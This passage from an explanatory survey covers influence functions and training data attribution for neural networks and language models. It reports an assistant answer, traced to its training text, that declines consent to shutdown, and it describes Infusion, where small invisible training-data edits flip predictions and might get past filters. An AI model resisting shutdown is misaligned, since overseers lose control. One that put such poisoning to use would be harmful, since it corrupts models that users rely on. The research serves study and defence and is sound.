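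$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \frac1n L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The second term rewards a higher loss on the removed example, and the third is the damping penalty. The first term replaces the training loss. It penalizes any change in the model's outputs on the training data, which it measures with the Bregman divergence. If $f$ is the new output for an example with label $y$, $f^s$ is the old output and $\ell$ is the loss as a function of the output, then

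$$D = \ell(f,y)-\ell(f^s,y)-\nabla\ell(f^s,y)^\top(f-f^s).$$

For half the squared error this comes to $\tfrac12(f-f^s)^2$. This no longer depends on the label, so training now pushes the model to match its own earlier predictions. The first term is therefore already at its minimum at the point where training stopped.

In the example where training stopped at 5, the PBRF without damping moves the fit to 3.33, a change of −1.67. The influence formula predicts −1.25. The difference is linearization error, and dividing the estimate by Cook's factor of $\tfrac34$ removes it.

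To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples from each of a range of models, one at a time. For regularized logistic regression all five parts were small. For neural networks the first three accounted for most of the discrepancy, and in most cases the other two were at least ten times smaller. On MNIST, the influence estimates had these Spearman correlations with the actual results:

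| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations with retraining are lower than most that Basu and colleagues found on MNIST. One likely reason is that Bae and colleagues removed random examples, most of which have little effect, while Basu and colleagues removed the most influential ones. The two groups also disagree about depth, which had no strong relationship with the gaps in Bae and colleagues' experiments.

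Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of the PBRF rather than of leave-one-out retraining. This is partly true by construction, because they built the PBRF around the starting point, damping and unfinished training that the formula assumes. The high correlations show that the two remaining errors are small. They argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, but it does not establish that a network would have labelled a photograph correctly if it had been trained without a certain image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a remedy for the original formula's poor performance.

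### Following an example's effect through training

The PBRF still ignores the steps by which a network reaches its final parameters. To include them, suppose each training step moves the parameters against the gradient with step size $\eta$, and give the example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left[\nabla R(\theta_t)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\right].$$

Let $r_t$ be the rate at which $\theta_t$ changes with $\epsilon$. Differentiating both sides at $\epsilon=0$ gives

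$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta H_t r_t - \eta\nabla L(z,\theta_t), \qquad r_0=0,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. The last term is the direct effect of the example at that step. The middle term accounts for the way earlier changes alter later steps. Researchers call this calculation unrolled differentiation.

In the four-number example, if training starts at the best fit of 4 with a step size of 0.1, the rate for the example 10 is 0.6 after one step and 1.14 after two. It levels off at 6, the value given by the influence function. In general, if $r_t$ stops changing, the equation reduces to $r=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$.

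TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves out the Hessian term. It multiplies the gradient of the training example by the gradient of the test example at several saved checkpoints and adds up the products, weighted by the step size. At any one checkpoint, this takes much less computation than an influence function. The computation grows with the number of checkpoints, however, and in practice people often use only the last.

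*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) identified the missing term. Without it, the score doesn't depend on the order of the training steps, even though a change early in training affects everything that follows. In the four-number example, TracIn's sum grows by 0.6 at every step and reaches 60 after 100 steps, but the correct value is 6.

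Schioppa and colleagues also found that convexity matters less for influence functions than people had thought. If the gradient is zero at the trained parameters and the Hessian there is invertible, slightly reweighting the data creates a new zero-gradient point nearby, and the influence formula gives its position to first order. But retraining may not lead to that point. In practice, the Hessian may also lack a stable inverse. In one of their networks, the lowest curvature was about −5, and a typical regularization of 0.0001 is too small to make that positive. They therefore restrict the calculation to the directions in which the curvature is largest in absolute value.

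Schioppa and colleagues found no solution for the way small differences between training runs grow. In a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the difference by $1-\eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $h$ is negative, this factor is above 1 and the difference compounds. They proved an upper limit on how far two runs can drift apart after a small change to the loss. In experiments with an image network and the language network BERT, the drift grew faster than linearly with the number of steps. The influence estimates became less accurate as training went on, even with all randomness removed.

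Schioppa and colleagues therefore argue that influence scores can predict only the effect of a limited number of further training steps. So to correct a wrong prediction, they took a few extra training steps on the influential examples instead of removing those examples and retraining. This worked on both text and images.

### Random differences between training runs

Retraining a single model is also an unreliable check on an influence estimate, because the result varies with the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order in which the network sees the examples. Suppose the loss on a test image typically varies by 0.1 between seeds, and removing one training example changes it by 0.001 on average. It would then take about 10,000 runs to reduce the random error of the average to the size of the effect.

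Most researchers treat this variation as a nuisance and average over several runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study it directly in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. (Training data attribution methods score training examples by their effect on a model's behaviour.) They treat a trained model as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and ask how removing an example changes that distribution.

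A training example can affect the average prediction or how much predictions vary between runs. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution as a whole changed the average only modestly but made the models disagree much more at the test point. A different example had the largest effect on the average, so a search based on average changes would have missed the first one. The researchers also used unrolled differentiation to predict which MNIST images would change the variance but hardly the average, and retraining confirmed the predictions.

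They also derived influence functions in a new way. They proved that, under assumptions that do not include a convex loss, influence functions approximate the distribution that unrolled differentiation approaches over a long training run. The levelling off at 6 in the four-number example is a simple case of this. The proof gives influence functions a justification in deep learning that the original derivation lacked, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy on an actual network. The growing differences that Schioppa and colleagues measured show what can happen when a run does not settle.

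### Datamodels, TRAK and rescaled influence functions

Datamodels, a 2022 method by Ilyas and colleagues, estimate influence without derivatives. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data and records each model's output on a test input. A linear regression then predicts the output from the list of included examples, and each example's coefficient is its score. Because the scores come from retraining, they reflect what training actually does, and averaging over many models reduces the noise. Training that many models takes a lot of compute.

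TRAK (Park et al., 2023) takes less compute and is closer to influence functions. It approximates the network near its trained parameters with a linear model whose features are the network's gradients, compresses those gradients with a random projection, and applies an influence formula to the result. Averaging over a few trained networks makes the scores more stable. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) includes TRAK, TracIn and ordinary influence functions among methods whose estimates have often matched retraining poorly.

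Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, carry Cook's leverage correction over from linear regression to other models by recomputing the Hessian without the removed example. In logistic regression this only requires dividing the influence estimate by $1-h$, where

$$h = p(1-p)\,x^\top H^{-1}x.$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability for the example and $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. The extra computation is negligible. An example with $h=0.8$ has five times the effect that the ordinary formula predicts.

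Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on image, text and audio data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples at a time. The image data included the dog and fish photographs from Koh and Liang's attack, represented by the same Inception features. The ordinary estimates were usually too small, and on the dog and fish data they became accurate only under strong regularization. The rescaled estimates stayed close to the true changes throughout.

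The correction also matters for finding poisoned data. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled copy of a test image to a training set and estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that image. The rescaled estimate was close, but the ordinary formula understated the effect, so a defender relying on it might overlook the mislabelled copy. All of these experiments used logistic regression on fixed features. The correction does not address the warm-start and non-convergence gaps, which cause most of the error when every layer is trained.

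### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) handles randomness by fixing the seed. The final parameters then depend only on the weight given to each training example, and a program can differentiate the test loss backwards through every training step. This gradient, called a metagradient, gives the exact first-order effect of each example on the test loss for that run. The predicted effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of their individual effects with the sign reversed.

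Predicting a single run is harder than predicting the average over seeds. A perfect method for single runs would also predict the average, because one could apply it to many runs and average the results, but a perfect method for the average can still be wrong about a single run. The derivative must also remain informative for changes as large as removing an example. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues modified training procedures to make this more likely, and computed metagradients for models with up to 2 billion parameters (*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, 2025).

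Chen and colleagues describe MAGIC's predictions as nearly perfect. The usual measure of how well predictions match retraining is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model without each of many random groups of training examples, then calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes. A score of 1 means the predictions rank the changes in exactly the right order.

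The main drawback is that each test input needs its own pass back through training, which takes about as much compute as training itself. One pass can handle a weighted combination of test inputs as easily as a single input, so Chen and colleagues trace a limited number of combinations and estimate the scores for each input from them. On an image network and a 92-million-parameter language model, their two versions of this method did better than existing alternatives with the same amount of compute.

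Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found in *MathaMAGICal* that MAGIC's accuracy depends heavily on the length of training it covers. They trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic problems in training required multiplying and then adding, and the test problems reversed the order.

Over a full run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-parameter model, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$. A standard 32-bit floating-point number cannot exceed about $10^{38}$, so almost 45% of the scores overflowed and were unusable. Limiting the size of the metagradient during the calculation gave usable numbers, but the linear datamodeling scores for two seeds were only 0.17 and 0.22. With 12 removals tested per seed, these scores are not distinguishable from chance.

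Short stretches of training gave far better results. Lee and colleagues traced 100 steps from each of four saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, and the scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. In the smaller model, a 400-step stretch scored −0.08, but it also used smaller batches, so its length may not be the only cause. On the same tests, the low-compute form of TracIn, which multiplies gradients at a single checkpoint, scored close to zero.

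The accurate scores did not carry over to other training runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer and scored the same blocks of text again, the new rankings had correlations of only −0.01 to 0.09 with the originals, but broader patterns were stable. For instance, arithmetic problems with worked solutions were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

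After a longer stretch of training with all the worked solutions removed, the model solved none of the 200 test problems. It solved 148 when the same number of random blocks was removed instead. The worked solutions had the same format as the test, so we can't tell whether the model needed them to learn arithmetic, the format, or both. But the result does show that a model can depend on a type of example even when its dependence on any particular example is due to chance in the training run.

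### Different scores describe different experiments

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that researchers often blame approximation error for disagreements between methods that estimate different quantities. An influence score depends on which aspect of the model's behaviour it measures, how it changes the training example, and what training follows the change. For example, leave-one-out retraining and influence functions change the example's weight by different amounts, and the dot product of two gradients estimates the effect of a single extra training step on the example.

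To keep approximation error out of the comparison, Li and colleagues used logistic regression on images of clothing, where they could compute each of these effects accurately. The ranking after one extra training step was similar to the ranking after five, but nearly unrelated to the ranking given by the inverse Hessian. Removing an example also produced a different ranking from giving it more weight.

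Ranking training examples by their effect on the loss also gave a different order from ranking them by their effect on the model's raw score for a label. Most methods use the loss by default, but someone investigating why a network prefers "fish" to "dog" may care more about the difference between the two labels' scores. In tests on finding wrong labels and tracing the behaviour of language models, Li and colleagues chose a measure that fit the behaviour in question and found relevant training examples that the default loss had obscured.

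## Tracing language model behaviour to training text

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous collection of text, then usually fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples. If a model completes "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington", an influence function should in principle identify the training passages that made this completion likely.

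Researchers usually measure influence on the log-probability of the completion, which is the loss with its sign reversed. A high positive score in this section therefore means that a training passage makes the completion more likely.

The main difficulty in tracing a language model's behaviour to its training text is the model's size. For a model with billions of parameters, the iterative method that Koh and Liang used to avoid storing the Hessian is slow, and it has to run again for every query. Computing a gradient for every training passage also takes about as much computation as pretraining.

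### Approximating the Hessian

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, calculated influence for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models studied this way before were image models with 300 million parameters.

They replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. This discards the curvature of the network and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of the output. The resulting matrix has no negative curvature, so damping always makes it invertible.

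A method called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) then makes the matrix small enough to invert. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within a layer, consider the weight that connects input $i$ to output $j$. For a single token, its gradient is $a_i s_j$, where $a_i$ is the value of the input and $s_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Each entry of the block is the average product of two such gradients, and K-FAC splits that average into two:

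$$\mathbb{E}[a_i a_k\, s_j s_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[a_i a_k]\;\mathbb{E}[s_j s_l].$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. The two factors on the right have only a million entries each, and inverting them is enough to invert the block.

K-FAC's split assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with $a=3$ and $s=1$ for half of the tokens and $a=1$ and $s=3$ for the rest. The correct curvature is 9, because $(as)^2$ is 9 for every token. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$, which is 5, by the average of $s^2$, also 5, and gets 25. Without damping, the influence estimate would be just over a third of its correct value.

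Grosse and colleagues therefore used EK-FAC, a version of K-FAC with corrected eigenvalues. It keeps the directions in parameter space that K-FAC identifies but measures the average squared gradient along each one directly, which gives 9 in the example. With many weights, the directions can also be wrong, and EK-FAC doesn't correct them.

They also calculated influence only through the layers that process each token separately, which hold most of the parameters. This leaves out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and the omission may matter. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) fine-tuned models on text classification data with deliberately added noise, used influence scores to remove 30% of the examples, and retrained. Scores from the middle attention layers were better at finding the damaging examples than scores from the embedding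 layers, which turn tokens into numbers. Averaging over layers could also let opposite effects cancel. But finding noisy examples in a fine-tuning set is a different task from searching pretraining text, so it is unknown how much the omission affects that search.

Retraining such large models to check the scores would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues compared scores with the PBRF instead, using small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the iterative method, and took far less time when there were many queries. Both matched it better than a plain dot product of gradients. The comparison does not measure how much the PBRF differs from retraining.

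To limit the number of training gradients, they first tried a keyword filter that kept the 10,000 passages sharing the most distinctive words with the query. This filter misses passages related to the query only in meaning. They also tried compressing the query gradients so that many fit in memory together, then comparing each training gradient with all of them at once. For most experiments they searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens this way, which was only a fraction of the pretraining text.

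### What the top-ranked passages looked like

In one query, an AI assistant declines to consent to being shut down and says it wants to go on existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages included one about Anglican bishops in colonial America and another about an Israeli coalition government. These passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were unrelated to its subject. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages included a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

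Grosse and colleagues saw the same pattern in another example. For an answer in which the assistant rejected a proposed trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, the smallest model's most influential training passage shared the phrase "race to the bottom" with the answer. The largest model's most influential passage discussed how to design objectives for a cleaning robot so that it would not damage its surroundings.

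Even in the largest model, a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. Reversing the order reduced the influence to almost nothing.

Influence was also spread widely. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. A score of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7, but no passage reached that score for the eight queries plotted for the largest model. The completions therefore seem to come from many passages rather than a small group.

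These observations come from people reading the passages, and sensible passages were more likely to be selected. Grosse and colleagues generally left out passages whose influence came from just a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, though they did not know whether the influence scores were errors. The assistant's answers also came from a fine-tuned model that was larger than any they analysed.

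### Compressing the gradients

TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, made it possible to search all of a model's pretraining text. They compute each passage's gradient once, compress it and store it for use with any later query. For a passage or query $z$, the stored vector is

$$g(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z)}{\sqrt{V}},$$

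and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the passage and the query.

$V$ holds the typical squared gradient of each parameter, so dividing by $\sqrt V$ keeps a few parameters with large gradients from dominating, but it ignores interactions between parameters. $P$ is a random matrix that reduces billions of numbers to 65,536. $R$ restores some interactions, but only between compressed numbers in the same block. Chang and colleagues also estimate $R$ partly from the queries, which reduces the weight of what all the queries share, such as their sentence template.

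Random compression approximately preserves the angles between gradients. An ordinary random projection to $d$ numbers typically changes the cosine between two unrelated gradients by about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.004 for $d = 65{,}536$. This error is small, but across 365 million unrelated passages, chance alone would push dozens of cosines above 0.02. Chang and colleagues' results for their largest model were still improving at $d = 65{,}536$, but they stopped there because the stored gradients already took up 87 terabytes.

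Taking the cosine discards the size of the gradient, so the score no longer estimates how much a passage changes the loss. But without this step, long and irrelevant passages with large gradients tend to rank highest.

### Keyword search finds more of the facts

Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in. They compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search that uses no information about the model. BM25 ranks passages by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. They also tried Gecko, which compares numerical representations of the texts' meaning.

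One measure of success was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the first passage stating the fact is at the top of the ranking, ½ if it is second, and so on. The other was the retrieved passages' effect on the model. Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, averaged over the top ten passages.

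| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts stated in the top 10 | Rise in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 is better at finding text that states a fact, but the passages TrackStar finds have more than twice as much effect on the model as BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

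However, the last column favours TrackStar by design, because comparing gradients at the end of training mainly predicts the effect of one more training step. A passage may have had a different effect during pretraining.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) obtained similarly modest results with EK-FAC in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. They then looked for the answers to 40 factual questions in the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found the answer for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. These figures may understate what EK-FAC can do, because the documents were only a sample of the pretraining data and each model had answered half the questions incorrectly.

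The two studies also differ on the effect of model size. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top passages were more likely to state the fact as model size increased from 154 million to 8 billion parameters. Ruis and colleagues found the opposite when they compared their two models, but only 16 of the 40 questions were the same for both.

### Influential text that does not state the fact

Text can make an answer more likely without stating it, so these results need not mean that influence scores are wrong. Chang and colleagues' model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top-ranked passage was about a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have learned to associate the first name with Ethiopia and guessed the city. For another query, about a man's native language, the top-ranked passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a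 reasonable guess.

Overall, 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the correct answer's name. Such passages can make a model more likely to produce that name in general. Passages that state a very common fact may also rank low because the model learned the fact early, so their gradients are small by the end of training.

Ruis and colleagues found another kind of indirect support when they also tested 40 mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations. The answers almost never appeared in the 500 most influential documents, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. But a document that influenced one slope question usually influenced others too, and the top documents for most of these questions included code or formulae for calculating a slope, a method that a model can learn and apply without having seen the particular answer.

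Not every odd result has such an explanation. For the fact that Cadillac originated in Detroit, TrackStar's top passage advertised a podcast about comics and films. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. Vitel and Chhabra reply that those tests averaged scores over all layers, and that choosing the layers better might improve the results.

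Pointing to indirect support is a weak defence of influence scores, because a reader can find some connection between almost any passage and a query after seeing both. A stronger test would establish beforehand which text the model needs.

### Removing the text and training again

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every training sentence their filter flagged as having it. They trained two models from the same starting values, one on the full text and the other on what was left. If only the first model handled a test item correctly, they concluded that it had learned to do so from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for that item came from the removed set.

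The models used the GPT-2 design, with training sets of between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammatical test item was a pair of sentences that differed only in whether they followed the rule, and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The largest models gave these results:

| Construction | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, sentences removed | Top-10 sentences from the removed set (best method) |
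|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Word order in "which" questions (wh-islands) | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |

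The last column includes only the pairs that the full model got right and the other model got wrong. On "which" questions the full model was barely better than guessing, so some of those pairs probably qualified by luck. Sindlinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter thresholds for how strongly each model had to prefer a sentence, and their conclusions did not change substantially.

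To isolate the rule being tested, researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. This subtraction was essential for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation. For the other cases, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well. In practice, someone investigating a model's output may not have a matching incorrect sentence to compare it with.

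To study facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used a set of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first for all three phrasings of the fact. They considered only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training text. They then removed the sentences containing both names, along with sentences mentioning only one if that name was fairly rare.

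The removal had surprisingly little effect. A model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia had learned 20.5% of 3,221 such facts, or about 660. The second model failed on only 261 of those 660, so it still got about 60% right without the removed text. The filter may have missed other ways of writing the names, or the model may have guessed from general associations.

For the 261 facts that depended on the removed text, at most 26% of the top ten sentences came from the removed set and contained both names. The figure was 35% for 52 facts in the other collection of text. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Many were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to comparing gradients by their cosine. In a very short text, a single name makes up most of the gradient, and the cosine does not reflect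 how small that gradient is.

They compared three methods, all using compressed gradients. K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, was generally the weakest. In theory, K-FAC is closest to the true curvature because it averages over next tokens sampled from the model's predictions, while TrackStar uses only the tokens in the text. The eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC hardly changed the ranking.

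How they applied K-FAC mattered more. In a small check with 16 sentence pairs per construction, they also scored sentences by processing the queries in batches, as Grosse and colleagues had done. The resulting rankings had Spearman correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from compressed gradients, yet the share of removed sentences in the top ten was at most 6 percentage points lower than with the best method. Two methods can therefore find relevant sentences about equally well but rank the other sentences differently.

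BM25 found the removed sentences for reflexive pronouns every time, probably because searching for "himself" is enough. It matched the best influence method on "which" questions and did worse on the other two constructions. It also did worse on facts, but there the subtraction puts it at a disadvantage, because subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves a keyword search with only the names of the countries. BM25 improved substantially when it used only the correct sentence, so its weaker result on facts does not contradict the finding of Chang and colleagues.

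Most of the top sentences from outside the removed set were related to the construction. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that the pronoun should match the boy. This makes indirect support more plausible, but nobody removed those related sentences to see whether they mattered. The experiment does show that the related sentences were not enough by themselves for the items that the second model got wrong. The models were also small, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one random seed for each amount of text.

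### Measuring influence on a concept

All of these methods start from the exact words of a completion, including words that have nothing to do with the behaviour of interest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure influence on an internal concept instead. They start with a direction $v$ in the network's activations, the values inside a layer, that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. If $a(x,\theta)$ is the activation for a test input $x$, the concept's strength is $f_v = v^\top a(x,\theta)$. Putting this in place of the log-probability gives

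$$-\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

the rate at which extra weight on the training example $z$ strengthens the concept. (Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign in their definition.) The rest of the calculation, including EK-FAC, stays the same.

They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Half of the examples in each fine-tuning set were bad and half were harmless. They ranked the examples, removed the most influential ones, fine-tuned the model again and had another language model rate its answers for evil or sycophancy. On all four datasets, removing examples by their influence on the concept changed the ratings more predictably than removing them by ordinary influence scores. Fine-tuning on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples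 could produce a model rated more evil than one fine-tuned on the whole set.

In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned privacy and free speech law. Ordinary influence scores pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the concept scores pointed to examples about criminality, historical oppression and conspiracy theories.

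The concept calculation takes as long as an ordinary influence function, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. Kowal and colleagues also derived much faster approximations by leaving out parts of the formula. One drops the Hessian and the effect of the parameters, and compares the activations for the training answer with those for the model's own answer. It takes 142 seconds. Another also drops the model's own answer, leaving only $v^\top a$, the strength of the concept in the training example, and takes 57 seconds. This last version does not estimate how training would change the model, and it sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were faulty solutions to arithmetic problems, a subject far from that of the test questions.

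On ordinary fine-tuning data, though, the simplest version did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations written by volunteers, which raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they used only the 5% of conversations that the 57-second method ranked as safest, the model still scored 67, and its evil rating was 0.8. These differences in the evil rating are small, and checking only what each conversation contains was enough to lower it. The evidence for measuring influence on a concept therefore comes mainly from the artificial datasets, where the researchers already knew which trait to look for.

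## Editing training data to change a model's behaviour

Influence functions can trace a model's behaviour to its training examples and show how to edit those examples to change that behaviour. Koh and Liang (2017) used them to flip single predictions of an image classifier, retraining only its last layer. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to networks in which every layer is trained, including small language models.

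### From attribution to attack

Rosser and colleagues start with a number $f$ that measures the behaviour they want, such as the log-probability of the label "ship" for a photograph of a car. They score the training examples by their influence on $f$ and select 100, which they describe as the ones that lower $f$ the most. For each one, they use Koh and Liang's formula for altered training examples, with $f$ in place of the test loss, to find the small change that should raise $f$ the most after retraining. They approximate the inverse Hessian with EK-FAC, then retrain on the edited data to check whether $f$ rises. Editing the selected examples worked much better than editing random examples or the ones that raise $f$.

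The method was tested on a small network trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The test consisted of 2,000 attacks, one for each combination of 200 test images and ten target labels. Each attack edited 100 training images, about 0.2% of the data, without changing their labels. The edits were too small to see. The probability of the target label rose in every attack, by 23 percentage points on average.

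The network predicted the target label in 10% of cases before the attack and 37% afterwards. The initial 10% is automatic, because one of the ten targets for each image is the label the network already predicts. In the other 1,800 attacks, the prediction changed to the target 547 times (30%).

In these attacks, the network trained on the original images for nine passes through the data and saw the edited ones only in the tenth. A real attacker would usually lack this advantage. The effect generally shrank when Rosser and colleagues introduced the edits earlier, so someone who plants images on the web before training begins should expect a weaker result. This fits Schioppa and colleagues' argument that influence scores predict the effect of only a limited number of further training steps.

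Rosser and colleagues also compared their edits with cruder attacks, using 50 runs of each. Random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits matters. Replacing one training image with a copy of the test image under the wrong label had less effect than the 100 subtle edits. Replacing 100 training images with such copies had more effect, although the subtle edits matched it in some runs. Infusion's advantage is therefore that it is harder to notice, since 100 identical mislabelled images would be easy to find.

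Rosser and colleagues found that edits designed for one small image network had some effect on another with a different design. They tried three test images for each pair of true and target labels. The probability of the target label often rose by 20 to 50 percentage points in the network that the edits were not designed for, but the results were uneven, and transfer was stronger in one direction than the other. The reported figures appear to be the best of the three images for each pair, so typical transfer is probably weaker.

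### Weaker effects on language models

The method was much less effective on text. Rosser and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to apply a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They then tried to make it use the wrong shift. In one case with a 29-letter alphabet, the wrong shift they had chosen gained more probability than any other, but the network remained confident in the right one. They had also edited the network's internal representations of the letters rather than the letters themselves, and no one could make such edits by planting text.

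The attacks did better with a 26-letter alphabet, especially when the correct shift shared a factor with 26. Networks that learn this kind of arithmetic often represent the letters as points on a circle, and Rosser and colleagues think the edits exploit regularities in that representation. An alphabet with a prime number of letters, such as 29, has fewer of these regularities. The researchers conclude that their method mainly amplifies what a model has already partly learned.

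They also edited real text, using a model with 8 million parameters trained on 2.1 million short children's stories. They tried to make the model favour one animal word where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" in place of "bee", by editing 100 of the 64,000 stories in the last stretch of training. Across 90 pairs of animals, the target word's probability rose more than that of the other animals, but the target became more likely than the correct word at only about 0.1% of positions.

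Rosser and colleagues suggest that such edits could get past filters for the target behaviour. But the edits changed about a tenth of each story, and a filter for unnatural text would probably catch the edited story they print, which begins "Once upon a stern there one".

### Rewriting an example instead of reweighting it

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why removing or repeating influential examples often has so little effect on language models. They did not try to hide their edits to the training data. They fine-tuned four open-weight models, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 instructions and responses. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

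They scored each training example by its influence on the probability of 300 abstaining answers, so giving more weight to a high-scoring example should make the model abstain more. They took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest. For each group, they tried deleting the examples, doubling their weight, and replacing their responses with stock sentences that either declined to answer or agreed to comply. They retrained from the same base model each time and kept the training data in the same order.

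Deleting or upweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Changing the weight or the number of examples did not help. Rewriting the same examples worked in both directions. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after training on rewritten responses that decline to answer:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
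|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
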